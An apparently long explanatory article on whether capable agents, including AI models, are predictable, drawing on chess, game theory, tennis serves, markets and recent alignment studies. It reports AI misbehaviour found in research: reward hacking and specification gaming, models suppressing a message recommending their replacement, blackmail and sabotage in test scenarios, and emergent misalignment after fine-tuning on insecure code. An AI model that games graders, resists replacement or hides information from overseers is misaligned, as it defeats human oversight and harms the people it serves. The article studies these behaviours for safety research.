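Dziwniel and Lu compared two models that differed almost only in whether they received clock information. Having it raised accuracy at predicting human moves by 0.7 percentage points overall and 2.5 points in severe time trouble. Their larger model predicted 57.9% of moves correctly under Maia-3's test rules, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. When they included very fast games and time trouble, the figures were 56.8% and 55.5%.

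### When the player outranks the predictor

Most of these predictors either play strong chess or have learned from millions of games by players like the one they predict. An amateur facing Deep Blue has neither advantage. The Maia study offers an indirect test, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recorded how often each pair of programs chose the same move in positions from human games. If a weak program always predicts that a stronger one will choose the same move it would, its accuracy equals their rate of agreement.

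The table shows how often three programs agreed with increasingly strong versions of Leela. The version numbers are Leela's internal ratings, which aren't comparable with human ones.

| Predictor | Leela 1600 | Leela 2200 | Leela 2700 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 44% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 29% | 37% | 43% | 47% |
| Maia 1100 | 39% | 48% | 54% | 57% |

From weakest to strongest, the same four agents became harder for Leela 1000 to predict but easier for Maia 1100 and Stockfish at depth 1. Leela 1000 was an early version that still played somewhat randomly, so it probably shared mistakes with its nearest successor that later versions no longer made. Maia 1100 and Stockfish at depth 1 already chose many sensible moves, and Leela chose more of those moves as it improved. Maia 1900 matched Leela 3200's moves more often (63%) than those of the 1900-rated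 players it had learned from (53%). It matched Stockfish at depth 15 less often (46%), so predictability depends on an agent's style as well as its strength.

A weak program can predict a stronger one even better if it is trained on the stronger one's games. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on games that Leela played against itself, in which Leela searched before each move. The best of these networks, without searching, matched Leela's move in 58.5% of test positions. Leela's play is partly random and many positions have several best moves, so even a perfect predictor would score well below 100%.

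*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) tested models with very little knowledge of chess, which received only the last four moves as text and not the rules. Accuracy was notably low for both the weakest players, rated 1000 or below, and the strongest, rated 2250 or above. Zhong et al. suggest that novices move erratically while experts depart from common patterns.

None of these studies had people predict a stronger engine's moves, so they don't show how often an amateur would correctly guess Deep Blue's moves, or whether those guesses would become less accurate as the engine improved.

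AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol can't show how predictable AlphaGo was on average, because it is a single move, remembered for being so unusual. The one-in-ten-thousand figure was also an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. AlphaGo could make that estimate because it had first learned from thousands of expert games, and it still chose the move.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page on the system's history, gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. The move helped him win that game, but he lost the match, so a move this surprising can also come from the weaker player.

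## When it pays to be unpredictable

Chess players take turns and see each move before replying, so the best move is still good even if the opponent foresaw it. When two sides have to choose at the same moment, correctly predicting the other side's choice can decide the result. A capable player then has a reason to be hard to predict, even by someone equally or more skilled.

### Matching pennies

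In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. The predictor wins if both coins show the same side, and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose the evader shows heads with probability *p* and the predictor has learned *p* from long experience. The predictor does best by always playing the more likely side, and wins with probability

$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

If the evader picks one of its two actions with probability *p* = 0.7, a predictor who always guesses that action wins 70% of rounds. The predictor's best win rate is lowest when *p* is ½, so the evader's safest play is to toss a fair coin. Game theorists call a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

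No predictor can average less than 1 bit of surprisal per round against an agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin, however much skill or computing time the predictor has. All of that uncertainty is H(q), the agent's own randomness. Chess players seem to become more consistent as they improve, which lowers H(q), whereas a good evader keeps it as high as possible. The evader's total wins over many rounds are still easy to forecast. It will win between 469 and 531 of 1,000 rounds about 95% of the time.

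An evader who shows heads or tails with equal probability wins half the rounds on average whatever the predictor does, but can't exploit a weak opponent. If the predictor plays heads 70% of the time, an evader who always shows tails wins 70% of rounds. Always showing tails is perfectly predictable, but it works until the predictor notices. How unpredictable an agent should be therefore depends partly on how good its predictor is.

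### Serves in professional tennis

A tennis server usually aims at the left or right edge of the service box, and the receiver has to guess which. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, illustrate the choice with invented chances that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
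| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

Once the receiver learns the pattern, a server who always goes left wins 58% of points, and one who always goes right wins 49%. A server who chooses sides at random, with an 8 in 15 chance of going left, wins 65% whatever the receiver does. In this example, being unpredictable raises the share of points won by at least seven percentage points.

If both players choose well, serves to each side should win equally often, because otherwise the receiver would do better to guard the more successful side. The direction of one serve should also not help predict the next. Gauriot and colleagues tested both predictions using camera-tracking data on 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches between 2005 and 2009.

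Men's results fitted the first prediction closely. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when they served left and 64.7% when they served right. Women's results fitted less well overall, but the mismatch came from matches in which the receiver ranked below 17th in the world. The study also reanalyzed a 1987 laboratory experiment in which 50 students played a simple card game 105 times, and their play failed the same test decisively.

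The second prediction failed for both sexes, because servers switched sides too often. The average correlation between one serve's direction and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. The estimates imply that, for players who serve to each side equally often overall, always predicting a switch would be right about 58% of the time for men and 66% for women. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, had found the same habit in ten top men's matches. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found no such pattern in soccer penalties, where a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time.

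Better male servers were harder to predict. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a forecaster who always expects the server to switch direction would be right about 62% of the time against the man ranked 100th and only 51% against the world number one. Rank made no detectable difference among women. The researchers suggest that being predictable hurts men more because their serves are faster and win more points outright. Some switching may help the server, if receivers return a serve better when it lands where the last one did, so the correlation between successive serves isn't purely a measure of error. Still, the men's results show that skill can make actions less predictable for a different reason than in chess, since playing tennis as well as the server doesn't help a forecaster predict the serves.

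### When the predictor has more computing power

An agent without a true source of randomness has to calculate its choices, and a predictor might work out the calculation. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studies this as an endless game of matching pennies between two computer programs. Each round, the evader outputs a 0 or a 1 and the predictor guesses which, and each can use the other's earlier outputs.

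Hibbard proves that for any limit on an evader's computing time per round, some predictor eventually stops making mistakes against every evader within that limit. This predictor works like Legg's slow predictor, which runs every program up to a certain length and follows the first one on its list that matches the data so far. Hibbard's version also gives each program the predictor's past guesses as input, because an evader can react to them.

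Only finitely many programs come before the real evader's on the list, and the predictor discards each one after a limited number of mistakes, so it eventually stops making mistakes. Likewise, an evader with enough extra computing time can simulate every predictor that runs within a given limit, work out the next guess, and play the opposite. Whichever side has a large enough advantage in computing therefore wins. But a player who chooses by flipping a truly random coin wins half the rounds against any opponent.

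The advantage the proof requires is enormous, as it was for Legg's predictor. An evader can use a strong pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit seed on an ordinary laptop, while a predictor that tried every seed would need up to 2^256 attempts. An evader with modest computing power can therefore stay unpredictable to a predictor with far more. A reader of *more on predicting agents* similarly suggests that an agent without true randomness could spend its computing time on pseudorandom numbers that others would need a lot of computation to reproduce.

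Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs that used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. The winner of a round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it. Adding more random choices prevented this. The experiments are weak evidence that computing power decides such contests in general, because the rules turned small leads into larger ones.

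### Doing the opposite of the forecast

An agent that learns what a predictor expects can do something else. This is called diagonalization, after a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Legg's bound on simple predictors also relies on it. Scriven (1965) used it in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic.

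Scriven imagines a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. If the person knows everything the predictor knows and can do the same calculation in time, they can work out the forecast themselves and then choose differently. This leaves the predictor no chance of being right, whereas a random choice would leave a 50% chance with two options and a 10% chance with ten.

The predictor can't escape by forecasting the opposite of its first answer, because the person will work out that step too and defy the final forecast. But Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument relies on an unstated assumption that both can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, including the person's own calculation about the predictor, and the person has to do the same for the predictor. Lewis and Richardson see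 no reason to accept that both can finish. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is right, and if the predictor runs out of time, it can only guess. If each waits for the other to finish, neither ever does. So the argument shows that any particular predictor can be defeated by some possible person, but not that some person could defeat every possible predictor.

Defying a forecast takes hardly any skill if the forecast is public. A one-line program can read a prediction of "heads" and print "tails". Capability matters when the agent has to work out a secret forecast, or notice that someone is making one, as when a language model recognizes that it is being tested. Even then, a bystander whose forecasts the agent isn't trying to defeat may be able to predict it easily. With two options, the bystander only has to predict the opposite of the first predictor's forecast. Scriven adds that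 an agent with *n* options can defy at most *n* − 1 predictors at once, because if *n* predictors each predict a different option, one of them must be right.

### Prices and mistakes that nobody can foresee

Competition can make something unpredictable without anyone wanting to hide it. The economist Paul Samuelson proved this for market prices in 1965, in a paper reprinted as Samuelson (2015), *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. In simplified form, let *V* be what an asset will finally be worth, and let *Iₜ* be all the information available at time *t*. Suppose the price always equals the expected value given that information:

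$$P_t=E[V\mid I_t]$$

The expected change in price is then

$$E[P_{t+1}-P_t\mid I_t]=E\big[E[V\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\big]-E[V\mid I_t]=0$$

The last step works because tomorrow's information includes today's, so the average of tomorrow's possible estimates must equal today's estimate.

Suppose a contract pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and traders give the candidate a 60% chance, so the contract costs $60. A poll due tomorrow is equally likely to raise the price to $80 or lower it to $40. Traders can predict that the price will move by $20, but not in which direction. If they expected an average price of $70 tomorrow, they would buy today until the price reached $70.

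The result holds only relative to the information in the price, so someone who has seen the poll early can predict the change. It also leaves out the return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks, although Samuelson extends it to prices that grow at a constant average rate. *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (Sims, 1980) shows that competitive prices follow the rule approximately over short periods but can depart from it over long ones.

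Yudkowsky uses markets as a model for agents much more capable than their observers. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to an observer in a given domain if the observer can't systematically predict the agent's mistakes there. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But people shouldn't expect to predict that it will overestimate by 10%, because it could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate.

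The idea also applies to plans. Suppose someone claims that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would follow a certain plan, and a listener thinks of another plan that would make more. If the machine is efficient relative to the listener, the listener should conclude that it won't follow the first plan, or that someone has misjudged one of the two plans. So even a weak predictor can predict that a strong agent won't choose a plan that is clearly worse than another available one, although the agent may choose a plan the predictor never thought of.

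Efficiency makes an agent's mistakes unpredictable, but not necessarily its actions. Anyone can predict that an efficient calculator will answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2. Efficiency is also a strong assumption. According to Arbital, companies are not efficient, since a company's share price often jumps when it finally drops a policy that many investors had long recognized as a mistake. A critic commenting on the entry adds that AI systems may be better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that many important questions arise before they are better in every way.

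One commenter tries to prove that any superintelligence must be efficient. If people could predict its errors, it could predict them too, and it would not keep a bias it knew about. This argument works only if the superintelligence has the relevant information and aims to give accurate answers. An agent rewarded for pleasing its users might knowingly give flattering estimates, and an observer who understood the reward could predict the direction of the error.

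### When being predictable pays

Promises and contracts are useful because they let other people predict what someone will do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road also do better if each knows which way the other will steer. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that being predictable can help even against an opponent.

Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" is unconvincing, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can confidently predict that the buyer will refuse, so a seller who values the house at less than $16,000 does best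 to accept that price.

The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can pay the third party to cancel it. It also fails, and there is no sale, if the seller has already made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000. Commitments can also keep the peace. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that ancient enemies exchanged hostages, which gave each side a visible reason not to attack.

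### Does capability give control?

These cases suggest that a capable agent can choose how predictable to be, by randomizing when being predicted would hurt it and committing to an action when being predicted would help. The top male servers and an evader with enough computing power to simulate its predictor both fit this idea. But capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this control.

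Hiding a choice can be very easy. A student flipping a coin could be less predictable than professional tennis players. But a more capable agent can find it harder to make a commitment believable. Schelling writes that intelligence and skill in debate "often have a contrary value" in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as stubborn as someone who really is. An opponent may also expect a resourceful agent to find a way out of its promise. Courts, reputations and representatives with fixed instructions can solve this problem, but they depend on other people as well as on the agent's ability.

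Being unpredictable can also reduce an agent's chance of success too much to be worthwhile. Suppose a chess player's two best moves give winning chances of 60% and 58%. Tossing a coin between them adds one bit of uncertainty and lowers the player's winning chance by one percentage point. If the second-best move gives only a 10% chance, the same coin toss lowers it by 25 points, so a player who wants to win will make the obvious move.

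The essay *more on predicting agents* suggests that an agent might change its goals to avoid being exploited. A commenter replies that the agent can keep its goals and randomize its actions instead, which usually achieves those goals better. For example, a player who mixes serves well is still trying to win the match, and anyone who knows that can use it to predict the result. The player would sometimes have to lose on purpose to make the result as unpredictable as the serves.

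## Predicting results requires knowing the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written that aim into its code. A language model's goals come from its training instead, so anyone predicting what it will aim for in new circumstances has to infer those goals from its behavior, its training or its answers to questions. A wrong inference matters more as the agent becomes more capable, because it gets better at bringing about results that the predictor didn't expect.

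### Many goals fit the same behavior

Suppose a chess player gives away its queen in every game and always loses. This record fits a player that wants to win but is bad at chess, one that wants to lose and is good at it, or one that has no goal and plays moves from a fixed list.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any agent's behavior is ambiguous in this way. The paper divides an agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner, *p*, which includes any mistakes and biases, turns those numbers into behavior. The result is the policy, π, which gives the agent's action in every situation. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

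Take a mouse that always turns left at a fork. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | How the mouse chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |

Whatever policy an agent follows, an observer can make it look perfectly rational by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Watching for longer can't reveal the agent's goal, because this is true even if the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation.

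When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and show that it doesn't help here:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
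2. Starting from the policy, a few lines of code produce each of the explanations in the table. They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. "She wants this and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "she wants the opposite and always chooses badly".

The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, and someone could contrive a language in which they aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

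Forecasting the agent's next action in the same environment doesn't require choosing between these explanations, because they all predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ if the agent becomes more capable. With enough lessons, the chess player who wants to win will stop losing, while the one who wants to lose will find quicker ways to do it. A complete record of a weak agent's behavior therefore can't by itself show what a stronger agent with the same goal would do.

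People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Dennett's method needs both kinds of assumption. A predictor who assumed only that the losing chess player was rational would conclude that it wanted to lose, so the predictor must also assume that it wants to win, as chess players usually do. For a trained model, the assumption about the goal is the doubtful one, because developers may intend one goal and produce another.

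### A predictable score, an unpredictable method

Developers who use reinforcement learning write down the rule by which the grader awards points. Someone who knows this rule can predict that training will raise the score, but the agent may earn a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, which is called specification gaming. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Someone could have correctly predicted its high score and still wrongly expected it to finish the race.

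Greater capability can make a predictor surer that an agent will score well but less sure that it will do the job the score was supposed to measure. Suppose 2% of the strategies an agent might try would exploit a flaw in the grader. An agent that tries 10 strategies has an 18% chance of finding at least one exploit, and an agent that tries 200 has a 98% chance. The predictor couldn't say in advance which exploit the agent will find without finding it too.

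Language models also do this, and researchers often call it reward hacking. In 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, collected test transcripts containing examples. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used METR transcripts in a scenario where a model reviews work by copies of itself, and tested whether the model would recommend deploying the copies despite the reward hacking.

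Knowing the grader's rule doesn't fully reveal the agent's goal either. The rule explains why training kept a behavior, but the predictor still has to guess what the agent will aim for when no one is grading it.

### Forecasting means without knowing ends

A predictor who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still predict some of the means it will use. In Arbital's example, an engineer who finds superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as energy, money and information. A coding agent needs access to the project's files whether it wants working software or only a passing test. It also can't achieve either goal if someone shuts it down first.

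The main objection to instrumental convergence is that an agent may not pursue a means that would help it reach its goal. Acquiring resources takes time and may provoke resistance, so an agent with a small task may do better without them. An agent may also follow rules that forbid a useful step, or not choose its actions by their long-term consequences. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behavior only for agents that plan ahead, and only when the benefits of the means outweigh its drawbacks. Järviniemi and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to apply the idea to language models, and they try to make it measurable.

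The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, placed 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something people hadn't approved. In one scenario, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples. They called six of the features strategic because these should matter to an agent that chooses actions based on their consequences. The strategic features included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and people's goals, and whether the unapproved action would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently.

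A model that suppressed the message in order to survive should do so less often when suppression would achieve nothing. But whether suppression would work had little effect on how often the models did it. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They add that their descriptions often made the action's effectiveness less obvious than the threats and conflicts, and that they don't know whether the models understood it as intended.

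Goals made more difference. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's, raised the rate of unapproved behavior in 92% of the cases where these features had a clear effect. Someone who knew about the conflict could therefore usually predict the direction of the change. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios until unapproved behavior appeared, and some models' responses included statements that they were being tested.

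Models' stated preferences give instrumental convergence more support. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked models about 20 simple scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other only 20%. Larger models' preferences among all four states fit a single set of rewards for the endings more closely, as they would if the models valued each starting state for what it led to. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

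Mazeika and colleagues also rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this preference didn't change as they became more capable. Most of the more capable models were increasingly averse to coercive power. A prediction that stronger models would favor every kind of power more would have been wrong about these preferences, although a model might still use power as a means without rating it highly as an outcome.

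### Do values become more coherent with capability?

If an agent's preferences are coherent, a predictor can use choices it has seen to forecast choices it hasn't. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, many times and in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

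$$\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two average utilities, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn *d* into a probability. If *x* has an average utility one point above *y* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* 76% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. Random choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 25% of triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities, so someone who has studied one already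 knows something about the others.

A model's repeated choices can reveal preferences that its description of itself leaves out. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that implied it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, though it might deny this if asked directly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that researchers can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without showing that the underlying values extend to new cases. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should still prefer it after someone adds more of whatever makes it good. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. A ladder of this kind might run from a treatment that relieves one symptom to a complete cure. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. Preferences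 passed the test if the share of wins, *p*, never fell as the outcome became stronger:

$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7$$

Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, some with written reasoning switched on and some without. On average, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models understood the ladders, because they preferred the stronger of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. The scores showed no trend with capability. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, written reasoning helped more than size:

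| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. It lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

This test is strict, because one small dip in the sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% of sequences would pass. A sequence that stays flat also passes. The win rates of Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, hardly changed with the strength of the outcome, so some of its passes may come from preferences that no increase in strength could overturn. A forecast that used the strength of the outcome and the identity of the alternative had a concordance of 0.92 on new comparisons, compared with 0.66 when Ajayi and colleagues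 shuffled the strengths. Models can therefore fail the test often and still make quite predictable choices.

*Propensity Inference* asks a different question, about what influences behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much better a statistical model fitted the behavior when it included particular features. Let *A* be the reduction in total surprisal from including the strategic features, *B* the reduction from including the others, and *C* the reduction from including all 12. The strategic features' share is then

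$$\frac{A+(C-B)}{2C}$$

The share averages what these features contribute alone and what they add to the other six, then divides by the total for all the features. If these features contribute 60 bits alone (*A*), the other six contribute 50 (*B*), and all of them together contribute 100 (*C*), the share is 55%. It was between 30% and 70% for most models, with no clear trend across four groups of increasingly capable models.

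| Study | What the models did | What the researchers measured | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chose between pairs of 500 outcomes | How well one set of utilities fitted the choices | Better fit |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Compared seven strengths of an outcome with fixed alternatives | Whether a stronger version ever won less often | None found |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Acted in simulated workplaces | How much strategic features explained unapproved behavior | No clear trend |

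These results are compatible, because a model can rank 500 very different outcomes consistently and still make small reversals between similar ones. The studies also covered different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues tested a wide range, while many of the models in *Incoherent Values?* were recent and already strong, and only its GPT-5.4 family allowed a direct comparison of sizes. A model's response to threats and conflicts doesn't show whether its values are coherent. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs predict decisions better in stronger models, but this can't settle the dispute because their prompts supplied most of the goals.

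The most consistent trend in *Propensity Inference* was that more capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's. But much of the effect in recent Claude models came from one scenario, in which a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This could be sabotage or ordinary caution, and we can't tell which by counting unsent emails.

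### How trained dispositions carry over

Developers know what they trained a model to do, but this can be a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned (further trained) several models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code. But GPT-4o also began to praise Nazis, say that AIs should enslave humans, and suggest poisoning a husband. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, but had almost never done so before the fine-tuning.

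The researchers hadn't predicted this result, which they named emergent misalignment. One of them, Jan Betley, told Quanta Magazine that it was a "totally accidental finding", and The Decoder reports that the results surprised the team. They looked further after they asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment with human values and it gave itself 40 out of 100.

Later experiments produced the effect in other ways. For example, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after reinforcement learning on models that write out their reasoning. But it doesn't appear reliably. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor features of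 the training data, such as the length of the answers, could strongly affect how quickly further training reversed it. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also misbehave in very different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so even an accurate forecast of the rate may not predict what a model will do.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the pattern is predictable. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its internal activity across the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no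 relationship.

That figure comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. Both choices tend to raise it, though Li and colleagues also found the relationship in many other layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. These methods can help someone predict where the effects of a known kind of harmful training will show up, but they first have to suspect that the training is harmful.

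Training on harmless traits can have unwelcome effects too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation.

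Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting these changes, using the rank correlation between forecast and result:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment | about 0.35 |
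| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Opus 5.5 is far more capable than the models whose behavior it forecast, yet its forecasts were much worse than copying the results from another model. It could read the test questions and scoring rules but had no results to learn from. Its greater capability did not make up for the lack of data on how similar agents had changed after fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues ran each fine-tuning experiment only once per model, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

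Developers also try to produce good dispositions that last outside training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It gave in 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant resisted temptation reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

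In another set of examples, much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on these examples matched the improvement from the best test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A low test score is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in new situations if its developers trained it on cases similar to the test.

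The same training can also have different effects depending on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first. Someone who knew only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted which values each model would adopt.

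## Are stronger models' errors more random?

A model's past failures are much more useful for predicting its next one if it repeats the same mistake than if it fails differently on each attempt. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If this holds for AI, knowing a model's goal would become less useful for predicting its behavior as the model improved, the reverse of the pattern in chess.

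### Ranking animals, people and companies

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the design. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, with 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and institutions alike, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

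The survey covered 11 people, and the six who ranked coherence disagreed widely. They may have understood the question differently, because it asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior and how much the entity undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a thermostat counts as more coherent than Google if coherence means having one well-defined goal. That may only show that smarter entities can pursue more goals and more complicated ones.

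The judges could also have called an entity confused because they didn't understand its plans. An amateur who can't see why Deep Blue sacrificed its queen might call the move self-defeating. The essay's author concludes that coherence, as these judges understood it, is unrelated to an entity's ability to harm others.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually apply this split to many separately trained models, but Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated attempts by one model. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

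$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum\text{Variance}}{\sum\text{Error}}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. A value near 1 means its average answer is nearly right and its errors come from answers varying around that average.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 60% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. With the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the average answer is (0.6, 0.4). The squared bias is the squared distance from the average to the right answer, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Each wrong attempt has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average squared error over all attempts is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Variance makes up the remaining 0.48, so error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

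| Share of right answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
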